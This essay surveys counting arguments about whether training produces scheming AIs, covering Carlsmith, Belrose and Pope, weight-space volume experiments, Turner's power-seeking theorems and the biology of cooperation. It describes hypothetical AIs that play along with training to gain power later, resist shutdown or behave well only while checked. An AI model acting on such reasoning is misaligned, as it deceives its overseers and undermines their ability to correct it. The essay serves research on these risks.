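The most carefully stated counting argument about AI concerns *schemers*, which are AIs that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers an AI that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than people. He estimates a 25 per cent chance that ordinary training methods would make such an AI a schemer.

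Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. It could earn the full reward because it wants gold coins, because it wants something that nearly always comes with them, or because it wants the reward itself. But an AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible over all of time might also earn the full reward. It could work out that training will change its goal if it performs badly, and that it will end up with more paperclips if it collects coins for now. An AI that wanted staples could reason in the same way. The *strict counting argument* generalises from this:

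1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward, provided that scheming is a good way to gain power.
3. So, among the possible AIs that get high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

A cruder argument is that friendly AI must be hard to build because most possible goals are unfriendly. Carlsmith compares this to concluding that cars must be hard to build because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. The strict argument is better because it counts only the AIs that training would reward highly, but he still doubts its last step, which infers that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more kinds of schemers. Bob may eat Mexican food because he prefers it, even if his area has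 ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Similarly, training might favour non-schemers as a class, even if there are few kinds of them.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the *hazy counting argument*:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up a schemer and still get high reward, with the same proviso.
2. So, unless we have some further reason to think that training won't produce a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously.

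Carlsmith admits that this reasoning is informal and not very principled. It still takes into account how many goals could give an AI a particular reason to play along with training. For example, an AI could also play along because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility much weight, since only one peculiar goal leads to it.

He also shows how quickly training could overcome a large count. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of training favours non-schemers by a factor of r. After n steps, the odds of getting a schemer are

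2^100 / r^n

If r is 2, the odds are even after 100 steps. If r is only 1.001, they are even after about 69,000 steps, and a large training run may have more than a million. But if r is exactly 1, because training treats schemers and non-schemers alike, the odds never change.

Carlsmith thinks training probably favours non-schemers a little, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning to scheme. In his toy calculation, a network can do at most 10,000 steps of reasoning in a row, and deciding to play along takes ten of them, or 0.1 per cent. A schemer might save some memory by having a simpler goal, but he estimates the saving is at most a millionth of the network's parameters. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real schemer.

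### The same argument applied to addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope's reply to Carlsmith, applies the same reasoning to whether trained networks overfit, a question whose answer we know. A network *overfits* if it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. A network that does well on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on examples it hasn't seen, so more of the possible functions overfit. By this reasoning, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

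Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 training problems. With 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, ways to assign an answer to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all the training problems right. A typical one does no better than guesswork on the remaining problems, and only about one in 10^185,000,000 gets more than half of them right, yet real networks learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

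Networks that overfit badly exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding networks for doing poorly on examples outside the training set. These networks got nearly all their training examples right but less than 53 per cent of the test examples, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Networks trained in the ordinary way on the same task got 98.5 per cent of the test examples right.

So we can't infer "training will probably produce a network that does this" from "more functions do this", and the strict argument needs a step like that. But the example is weaker evidence about schemers. An overfitted network gives wrong answers on new problems, so a test exposes it. A schemer would give right answers both in training and on the test, and misbehave only when it had a good chance of succeeding. We therefore can't tell whether networks are schemers just because they pass tests.

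Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails too, because there are also "lots of ways" to overfit. Carlsmith answered that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tried training large networks. He returned to Bob, who now lives in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. If Bob goes golfing, we learn that he likes golf, but not much about where he eats. Similarly, learning that training avoids overfitting tells us about schemers only if both depend on the same preference in the training process. That seems right, but it means the hazy argument has little force once we have any direct evidence about training, as Carlsmith accepts.

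Others reply that networks generalise partly because researchers spent years finding out how to train them, so the early pessimists were partly right. But Belrose and Pope note that wider networks can compute more functions than narrow ones and yet usually generalise better, which is the opposite of what counting functions would lead one to expect. Still, the history isn't entirely reassuring, because researchers could see when a network had overfitted and try something else, which would be much harder with a schemer.

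Belrose and Pope end their essay by putting the chance that schemers arise spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less. A figure that low needs evidence against schemers, and showing that an argument for them is bad doesn't provide it. Their essay briefly offers some. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. But language models already have to respond very differently to sentences that differ by one "not", so this tendency can't be decisive.

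### Choosing a chord at random

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong. If we don't know a book's colour, we can reason that it is either red or not red, and give red a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue also get 1/2 each, and the three probabilities add up to more than one.

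Choosing a more natural list of outcomes doesn't always avoid this problem, because several lists can seem equally natural. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed this in 1889. He considered an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and asked how likely a random chord of the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

Suppose we pick the two ends of the chord at random on the circle, then turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side only if its second end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.

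We could instead pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius. The midpoint of each side of the triangle is halfway between the centre and the circle, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, and the probability is now 1/2.

Or we could pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

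All three calculations are correct, and anyone who carried out one of the procedures with a pencil would get the predicted answer. The question has no single answer because "at random" doesn't specify a procedure, or sampling measure. *Against Self-Location* (2024) adds that even a finite list of outcomes may not avoid the problem, because it may be the wrong list. With AI goals, it is unclear whether "make paperclips" should count once or once for every size of paperclip. Friendly goals also come in many versions, and there is no agreed way to count them.

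Belrose and Pope conclude, as many philosophers do, that the principle is false, but we need something like it. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give each of them a probability of about 1/1,000. Carlsmith used this example in his reply and asked what the critics would replace the principle with. Part of the answer is that we know a good deal about the outcomes in the murder case, such as that each resident is one person and that murderers are people, but have no comparable knowledge about a list of goals.

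The philosopher Michael Huemer would keep the principle but apply it only to the facts that explain the others. If an AI had a separate part that held its goal and drove everything it did, we might then be able to count goals. Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks have such a part. On their view, a network learns many habits that depend on the context, and its "goal" is only our summary of them. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk of a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate, but it would be very unlikely to blackmail the administrators.

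That example shows that a score inside a system needn't work like an ambition, but it doesn't rule out AIs that have ambitions. A person can buy a ticket to New York because they want to be there, and developers are trying to build AIs that can plan at least as well as people do.

### Counting weights instead of functions

Some defenders of counting arguments say that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights rather than functions. Training adjusts weights, and many settings can compute the same function, much as many RNA sequences fold into the same shape.

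A simplified example treats a network as a computer file of one megabyte, or eight million bits. If the file stores its training examples in a table that takes up half the space, the other four million bits can be anything, so there are about 2^4,000,000 such files. A short program that has learned the general rule might take up only 8,000 bits. The remaining 7,992,000 can be anything, so there are about 2^7,992,000 files of this kind. Almost all the functions that fit the data overfit, but files containing the rule vastly outnumber files containing the table. On this way of counting, we should expect networks to generalise, so their success at addition is no objection. (How well a count of weights predicts what real networks learn is an empirical question.)

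In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity arguments amount to the same thing, since a simpler design leaves more bits free to vary. Byrnes thinks this favours schemers, because a helpful design needs bits to specify helpfulness, while a design that will scheme for whatever goal it happens to have doesn't need to specify the goal. Byrnes also says that the count is negligible evidence if the AI isn't capable of scheming.

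This repairs the argument, but the repaired version depends on how many bits each design needs, which nobody knows. A schemer needs the machinery for planning and deception. Byrnes assumes that any powerful AI will have that machinery anyway, in which case scheming requires no extra storage for it. The machinery would still take time to run, and Carlsmith thinks running time matters more than storage.

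### Would almost any measure make friendly goals rare?

In the 2026 exchange about legs and superintelligence, the commenter who thought friendly networks were rare accepted that we don't know the right measure, but argued that friendly goals would be rare under almost any measure that didn't have a lot of very specific information put into it. The other participant called this a counting argument about counting arguments.

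Taken literally, the claim that friendly goals are rare under "almost any" measure has no definite meaning until someone says how to weigh the measures, because there are infinitely many. For every measure that makes friendly goals rare, we can make another that makes them common by moving half of the probability onto them.

A better version of the argument counts bits of information instead of measures. If a trait has a probability of 2^-k under coin flips, then raising it to about 1/2 takes roughly k bits of information about which designs have the trait. In AI, that information has to come from training or from the design of the network. This seems correct, and it is a good reason not to expect friendliness by default.

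But the amount of information needn't be large by the standards of training. The commenter suggested, as an illustration, that one in 10^9999 random superintelligent networks might be friendly. Overcoming those odds takes about 33,000 bits, or four kilobytes, which is a page or two of text, and language models learn from trillions of words. However, an example only helps if friendly and unfriendly networks would respond to it differently. If both would give the same answer, r is 1 and the example provides no bits, however long it is.

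The commenter then guessed that a network trained on human text would have about a 20 per cent chance of being friendly, and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. The commenter said these were the first numbers that came to mind. The starting figure matters little here, because one in 10^99 would presumably have led to much the same guesses.

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay later had a similar disagreement. One argued that most goals are misaligned under every measure that seems reasonable. Another replied that once we weight goals by how likely they are, counting them adds nothing to the argument. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong.

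The second commenter also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Going right and getting the coin both fitted the training games, and the AI learned to go right. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the games was enough to correct this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted the new set of games. So it took few examples to correct the AI's goal once somebody knew what to vary.

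### The comparison with creationism

Gyges argues that the case for inevitable AI doom makes the same mistake as a well-known case against evolution. Creationists count the possible proteins, point out that hardly any of them work, and conclude that working proteins could not have arisen by chance. They put the odds at one in 10^77 or one in 10^150, or compare it to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. Gyges objects that this treats evolution as a single leap, when it proceeds in many small steps, like a person walking a mile.

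Working designs also often resemble one another. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light in our eyes are about 96 per cent similar, so one can evolve from the other fairly easily, though either would be very unlikely to arise from scratch. Gyges thinks the same is true of AI, because developers start from existing systems and train them on data produced mostly by people.

The comparison is fair to anyone who argues directly from the number of possible minds to the minds that training will produce, because both arguments leave out cumulative selection.

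However, the creationist and AI arguments have different conclusions. Creationists say that selection can't reach extremely rare designs, and a single example of it reaching one is enough to refute them. People who worry about AI already believe that training can reach extremely rare designs, since a superintelligent network is one, but they doubt that it will reach the friendly ones.

Biology doesn't help much with that doubt, because natural selection keeps whatever works for the organism or its genes. It produced the mosquito's mouthparts, which are highly improbable and work very well for the mosquito but harm the people it bites. AI developers want something more specific than a design that works. Their position is more like Dawkins's when he tried to find his lost insects again with only the drawings to go by, because they can see what a network does but can't easily tell why.

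Gyges answers that developers choose what to select for, and that their choices are full of human concerns. If so, training differs from natural selection in a way that favours friendliness. But this is a claim about what training rewards and what networks learn from it, so we need evidence about training to support it. Gyges doesn't claim that AI is inherently safe, and accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster.

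### Counting reward functions

Gyges also notices that people who stress the variety of possible minds expect nearly all capable ones to share some intermediate goals. This idea, called *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping their options open. An AI that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make staples both have reason to avoid being switched off. Scheming would be another example of convergence, since many different goals could lead to it.

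Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They considered agents that move between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

In a simple case, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one room, where the agent will stay. The right door leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them. Each of the four rooms has a different reward, and the hall's reward doesn't count. There are 24 ways to arrange the rewards, and the largest is behind the right door in 18 of them. The right door is therefore the best choice in three-quarters of the arrangements, whatever the four rewards are.

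The theorem extends this to much more complicated environments. In the theorem, "most" means that if we take any set of rewards and shuffle them among the states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour keeping options open as favour giving them up. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the example of the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it best to stay alive for at least one more step. The paper also extends the result to agents that are not perfectly optimal, as long as changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes.

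This is a count over reward functions, and it needs a further premise to predict anything about real AI, because developers don't shuffle rewards at random. A developer who wanted the agent to use the left door could choose one of the six arrangements that make it do so. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds that the prediction holds only insofar as trained agents optimise the reward function used in training.

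Turner has since criticized this use of the theorems, calling the two papers irrelevant counting arguments and regretting thousands of hours spent on such proofs. Turner's main objection is that in modern training, the reward controls how strongly the program adjusts the network's weights after each action, which doesn't settle whether the network will have reward, or anything else, as a goal.

The theorems are still true, and the informal idea of instrumental convergence doesn't depend on them. If training produced an AI with an ambitious long-term goal, that AI would usually have some reason to avoid being switched off, whether it wanted to cure diseases or make paperclips. This is a good reason to be careful with AIs that have such goals, but it isn't evidence that training will produce them.

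### Positions since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The claim that a mature AI's preferences are vanishingly unlikely to match ours, however people train it, comes from this book. In its online supplement, they argue that an AI would pursue something other than what it was trained to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. They also say that most possible goals that would lead an AI to act friendly have bad results when the AI pursues them hard.

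Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the same argument would apply to a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many goals could lead someone to share cookies, including poisoning everyone, and perhaps most of them aren't generous. Without specific evidence of a plot, we rightly ignore the possibility of poison. They think we should treat friendly behaviour by AI the same way, especially since millions of people use these systems every day, often in situations that never came up in training.

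The cookie example shows that listing possible motives doesn't show that any of them is likely. But we trust the colleague because we know a lot about people, who rarely poison one another and who have similar biology and upbringing. How far this reasoning applies to AI depends on whether learning from human text gives a network human motives or only the ability to imitate them. Barnett and colleagues argue that even the bad behaviour of current AIs looks human rather than alien. One commenter replied that this wouldn't make them safe, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also be disastrous.

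Few participants now defend a plain count of goals. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on an analogy with evolution, and the 2026 commenter wanted the count only as a starting point. The other participant in that exchange would give a count less weight the further its measure is from how developers train AI.

Another approach is to start from the selection process and ask which motives lead to behaviour that training would strengthen. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* defends this approach but points out that different motives can produce identical behaviour in training and radically different results after deployment. It also warns that the model leaves out reflection. An AI that thinks about its own goals might change them, and we couldn't predict how from a count of goals or a record of its rewards.

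## How common are well-behaved networks among possible networks?

Training adjusts a network's weights, so a count of weight settings might predict the results of training even if a count of functions doesn't. The two counts can differ greatly. For example, a single unit with two inputs, each on or off, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number, and answers yes if the total is above zero. There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four possible inputs, and only two of them, an eighth of the total, give the same answer every time. But if we draw both weights and the third number at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the unit gives the same answer every time in about 55 per cent of draws. It answers yes only when both inputs are on in about 1.5 per cent of draws. No setting of the three numbers makes it answer yes only when exactly one input is on.

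### Simple functions take up more room

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the same imbalance in a larger network with seven on-off inputs, two layers of 40 units and a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network could compute nearly all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the network's weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which function it computed each time.

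If every function had been equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly have included no function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and their probabilities closely followed the formula

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln N)

Here N is the number of functions and r is a function's rank, starting from the most common. Since ln N is about 89, the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89, and the tenth about 1 in 890. The formula implies that the rarest function is over 10^38 times less likely than the most common, but ten billion draws are too few to confirm this, because the rarest functions almost never appear.

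All the common functions were simple, meaning that a short description could specify each function's 128 answers. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried several distributions for the weights and found that the choice had very little effect. Martin and colleagues describe the same kind of bias toward simplicity in RNA shapes and biomorphs.

If real data mostly follow simple patterns, a bias towards simple functions should help networks to learn. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by varying the strength of the bias. In the type of network they used, drawing the starting weights from a wider bell curve weakens the bias. Their preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), describes ten-layer networks that learned the right answers for 64 of the 128 inputs and were then tested on the other 64. Networks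 with the strong bias made far fewer mistakes than those with the weak bias when the rule behind the answers was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. Choosing at random, with equal probability, from all 2^64 functions that fit the training data was no better than guessing.

A bias towards simple functions has to be strong to offset the number of complex ones, because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^-K, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. This was roughly true of the networks with the strong bias. In those with the weakest bias, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but the networks overfitted because complex functions so greatly outnumbered simple ones. So the rarity of a trait among possible networks can still matter even when training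 favours that trait by a factor of 10^25.

### Gradient descent compared with guessing

The usual training method, *gradient descent*, moves the weights down the slope of the loss. One could instead draw weight settings at random until some fit the training data. If both methods produced the same functions, we could predict the results of training from the share of fitting settings that compute each function.

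*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared training with random drawing of weights, using networks that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Each network had two layers of 1,024 units and was trained on 10,000 images until it got them all right. The researchers trained the network a million times from different random weights, and each time recorded its answers to the same 100 new images, for which 2^100, or about 10^30, sets of answers are possible. Drawing weights at random until they fitted all 10,000 training images would have taken far too long, so the researchers estimated the results with a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

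A few tens of those 10^30 sets of answers made up 90 per cent of the results of gradient descent and 90 per cent of the estimated results of random drawing. The two methods' probabilities for individual sets usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 per cent for gradient descent and 1.61 per cent for random drawing. The probabilities also correlated strongly in similar comparisons with pictures of clothes, film reviews and radar data.

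Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, drew weights at random instead of using the approximation, a method they call *guess and check*. It works only with very little data, because a network that guessed at random would get 32 yes-or-no answers all right only once in about four billion tries. They therefore used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. Their network had over 10,000 weights. The networks they found by guessing classified new images about as well as those they trained by gradient descent. The researchers concluded that good solutions take up more of the space of weights than bad ones, which they call the *volume hypothesis*.

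The slides for the talk *Loss landscape is all you need* acknowledge that the comparison included only networks with similar losses, after adjusting for the size of the weights. Without that restriction, gradient descent would have done much better, because most of the networks that guessing finds only just fit the data.

Another problem, identified in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024), is that Chiang and colleagues started gradient descent from unusually large weights, which made it stop improving soon after it fitted the training images. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 networks for each method. With the large starting weights, gradient descent got 83.6 per cent of new images right and guessing got 82.8 per cent. Standard starting weights raised gradient descent to 96.3 per cent but did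 not improve guessing. When Peleg and Hein further trained networks found by guessing, nearly all improved.

Guessing between 0 and 7 would be right half the time. Requiring a random network to fit 16 images raised its accuracy from about 50 to 83 per cent, and gradient descent raised it to 96, so both the space of weights and the training method contributed in this experiment. Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks did better when trained by gradient descent but not when their weights were guessed, so the number of weight settings can't explain that improvement. They object that the approximation Mingard and colleagues used doesn't apply to networks of practical width, although the layers in that study were fairly wide.

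Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a simplified network that has to reconstruct a simply patterned table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data. They also proved that it improves with depth until it is perfect, though this proof covers a narrower class of networks. In their experiments, gradient descent did well on both wide and deep networks.

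Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered more realistic networks, and proved that a random network that fits the data will probably do well on new data if a much smaller network could explain the data and there are enough examples. The reason is that the small network can sit inside the large one in an enormous number of ways. If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, the error after n examples is at most about

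w × d × W × D / n

leaving out some constants and slowly growing factors. Doubling the width of the large network therefore doubles the number of examples the guarantee requires, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. The guarantee even survives some false labels in the training data. But nobody could run this method on a large network, and the proof doesn't show that gradient descent behaves like it.

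### Bad networks close to good ones

Belrose and Pope, arguing against Carlsmith, cited badly overfitted networks from Tom Goldstein's group. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) made these networks by "poisoning" the training, which means adding a reward for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. When trained on photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both got every training image right. On new images, the ordinary network got 97.1 per cent right and the poisoned one 28.2 per cent.

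On a simpler task, Huang and colleagues found poisoned solutions close to the path of ordinary training. They stopped training at regular intervals and switched to the poisoned loss, and each time they soon found a bad solution nearby. Without the switch, training passed close to all of these solutions and still ended at a good one.

They think it did so because the bad solutions take up so little room. To measure the region around a solution, or its *basin*, they moved the weights in each of 3,000 random directions until the loss rose above a fixed limit. For the house numbers, the basins of good solutions had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those of bad ones. Such ratios arise easily when there are many weights. In a network with 270,000 weights, a basin that is 10 per cent wider than another in every direction has 1.1^270,000, or about 10^11,000, times the volume.

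This seems to conflict with Peleg and Hein's conclusion that the solutions that do best on new data fill only a small part of the space of solutions that fit the training data. Both findings can be true if most networks that fit a few examples are mediocre, because poisoned networks and very good ones would then both be rare.

The solution that the widest range of weight settings produces isn't always the right one. Huang and colleagues trained a network to separate two sets of points that a circle could divide. When the gap between the sets was wide, the network found the circle. When the gap was very narrow, a circle still separated the points, but only a precise setting of the weights would produce it. The network instead learned an irregular boundary that picked out the points of one set and stayed well away from those of the other.

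### The chance of drawing a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, applied a similar method to a language model. They started from the trained weights and moved in a random direction until the model's predictions had changed by an average of 0.01 nats, a unit of information. At that point, the altered model gives roughly 1 per cent less probability to the words the original would choose. They repeated this in many directions to map a region around the trained weights, then estimated the probability that weights drawn from the usual starting distribution would land in it.

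For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate was one in 10^360,000,000. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to picking a particular atom in the observable universe at random 4.5 million times in a row. The estimate is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. Computers often store such weights in only 16 bits each, so the true probability may be much higher, or training may have moved the weights to values the starting distribution hardly ever produces.

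An error in that direction would not be surprising, because the method tends to underestimate volume. In a space with so many dimensions, a few unusually long directions contribute most of the volume, and a random sample will probably miss them. Scherlis and Belrose say that the simplest version of the method, which Huang and colleagues used, usually gives estimates that are too low by millions of orders of magnitude. They reduced the underestimation by testing more of the directions in which the model's behaviour changes slowly, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volume.

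Training still produced this small, unremarkable language model, although it is far rarer among random networks than the one in 10^9999 that the commenter in the 2026 exchange imagined for friendly networks among superintelligent ones. That comparison holds even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 10^100,000,000. Friendliness may still be hard to reach, because next-word prediction gives a clear signal on every word of the training text, and we don't know whether training contains a comparable signal for friendliness.

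The estimate covers only the region around one set of weights. Swapping units within a layer, for example, gives different weights that behave the same way. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10^2,568 such rearrangements, which is a trivial correction to a number with 360 million zeros. But quite different weights may also work equally well, and nobody knows how many of these there are.

We also learn little from the region about behaviour in rare situations. Suppose an altered model differs enormously from the original, by 100 nats, but only on one word in a million. That adds 0.0001 nats to the average, far below the limit of 0.01. So the region around a well-behaved model could include models that behave badly when a rare opportunity arises, which is the case that matters for a cooperative disposition.

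Scherlis and Belrose hope that such volume estimates could eventually help to detect scheming. They have some encouraging evidence from an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. By the end of training, its poisoned version had a smaller volume than the normal one, even when they measured both using only images on which the two behaved alike. However, a poisoned network has to get many unrelated images wrong, which presumably takes a lot of information. A schemer might follow a fairly simple rule about when to misbehave, so its volume need not be unusually small.

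### Does the path matter?

All these counts leave out the order in which a network learns things. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes between training with high and low *path dependence*. If path dependence is high, training runs that differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their examples can produce very different networks. If it is low, similar runs produce essentially the same network.

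The distinction affects which arguments about AI goals are relevant. If path dependence is low, we can ignore the history of a run and ask which solutions training tends to produce among those that fit the data. The volume of each solution may be a useful guide. If path dependence is high, we need to know the history, because it could matter, for instance, whether a network learns to be helpful before or after it learns that it is in training. Low path dependence would make training more predictable but not necessarily safer, because if one run produced a schemer, the others probably would too.

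The million training runs on odd and even digits are evidence for low path dependence. Each network got about two of the 100 new images wrong. There are 4,950 ways to choose two images from 100, so random mistakes would have produced thousands of different sets of answers. Instead, a few tens of sets made up 90 per cent of the results, so networks with different starting weights must have tended to make the same mistakes.

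Those networks had 10,000 examples to learn from. When Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained networks on only 64 examples, a thousand random starts led to many different functions. Runs therefore seem to agree more when the training data determine more of the answers. This calls for caution about dispositions, because training data may give little guidance on what an AI should do when it could gain power unnoticed. The runs on digits also showed agreement on only 100 ordinary images, and might have differed on stranger ones.

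In *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected* (2025), an algorithm built paths from one trained network to another along which the loss stayed low, for three types of image classifier. If this is true in general, different training runs end in the same connected region of low loss. But training might never follow such a path. Low loss also shows only that a network fits the data, so two networks on the same path could still behave differently in situations the data don't cover.

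### Measuring a disposition

Nobody seems to have measured what share of weight settings gives a network a cooperative disposition. The experiments above used simple tasks or measured only how closely one network's predictions matched another's. They show that volume can influence which networks training produces, but not whether cooperative networks occupy more volume than uncooperative ones.

Even if we could recognise cooperation, we couldn't find out how common it is by sampling networks at random. We want to know what share of *capable* networks cooperate, and if even a small language model is anything like as rare as the estimate for Pythia, random drawing would never produce one to examine. A related problem is that a single network may misbehave too rarely for tests to catch it, and calculation might eventually help with that. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more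 efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to estimate a simple layered network's average output without running large numbers of inputs through it. The work is partly meant to help estimate the probability of rare events, including some that may never have come up in training. So far, the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks with random weights.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating what share of the possible *starting* weights lead, after training, to a behaviour seen in a trained network. This would be more useful than the share of all weight settings because it is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, so no further argument from volume to likelihood would be needed. Anyone can check whether a network recognises digits by looking at its answers, but measuring a cooperative disposition would first require a test that a network couldn't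 pass merely by behaving well while somebody was checking.

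## When does selection favour cooperation?

Cooperation is easier to study than a disposition because biologists define it by its effects and by why it evolved. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) count a behaviour as cooperation if it benefits another individual and selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. Elephants produce dung that feeds dung beetles, but this isn't cooperation, because they would produce it anyway. A bacterium would be cooperating if it evolved to release more of a waste product because another species eats the waste and releases something useful in return.

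Cooperation in this sense need not be a sacrifice. Suppose one of two animals spends 1 unit of energy to get food worth 3 units, which they share equally. The animal that got the food gains 0.5 units overall, which is less than its partner's 1.5 but more than if it had done nothing. West and colleagues call this mutual benefit, and use *altruism* only for behaviour that reduces the number of offspring the helper has over its lifetime.

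The definition does not specify what an animal would do if nobody could notice. An animal that helps only when others are watching is cooperating in the biological sense but lacks a cooperative disposition.

West and colleagues also distinguish a behaviour's survival value from the mechanism that produces it. For example, selection may favour feeding one's own young, while the mechanism is an urge to feed any open beak in the nest, including a cuckoo's. A disposition can therefore extend beyond the cases that led selection to favour it, especially if the animal can't easily tell those cases from others.

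### How helping can pay

Suppose that an animal that helps another loses *c* offspring, and the other gains *b*. If b is 3, c is 1 and every animal helps, each gains 2 on average. But if one of 101 animals stops helping, it gains 3 while the others gain 1.97. Defectors, the animals that don't help, therefore multiply until no cooperators are left, and then no one gains anything. For cooperation to evolve, something has to direct the benefits of helping towards the animals that help, or towards their genes.

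**Kinship.** A gene that makes an animal help its sister may also be present in the sister, so her extra offspring can spread it. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours such help if

r × b > c

Here r is relatedness, roughly the chance that the two animals share a gene through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. If b = 3 and c = 1, rb is 1.5 for a full sibling, which is more than c, so helping can evolve. For a cousin, rb is only 0.375. J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which rb equals c. The animals don't need to recognise their relatives. If the young settle close to where they were born, an animal that helps all its neighbours will mostly be helping its family.

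Hamilton's rule is hard to apply because, as Allen (2025) points out in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, nobody can directly measure how an act changes an animal's expected number of offspring, and the effects of several helpers often don't simply add up. Researchers usually fit straight lines to data on helping and offspring, and use the slopes as b and c. The rule then always gives the right answer, but only because the calculation already includes whether the trait spread, so it predicts nothing new. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) allows for curved relationships, as when some help is useful but too much is harmful. Allen thinks this describes such cases better, though it doesn't predict the outcome either.

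**Repeated meetings.** Two unrelated animals can both gain by taking turns to help. A simple strategy for this is *tit-for-tat*, which helps in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. If w is the chance of another round, the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − w). Two tit-for-tat players each gain (b − c)/(1 − w), while a defector who meets one gains b once and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat players therefore do better among themselves than a defector does among them if

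w > c/b

With the same costs and benefits, w must be greater than 1/3. If w is 1/2, the players meet twice on average, and tit-for-tat gains 4 against the defector's 3. If w is 1/5, tit-for-tat gains 2.5 and the defector still gains 3.

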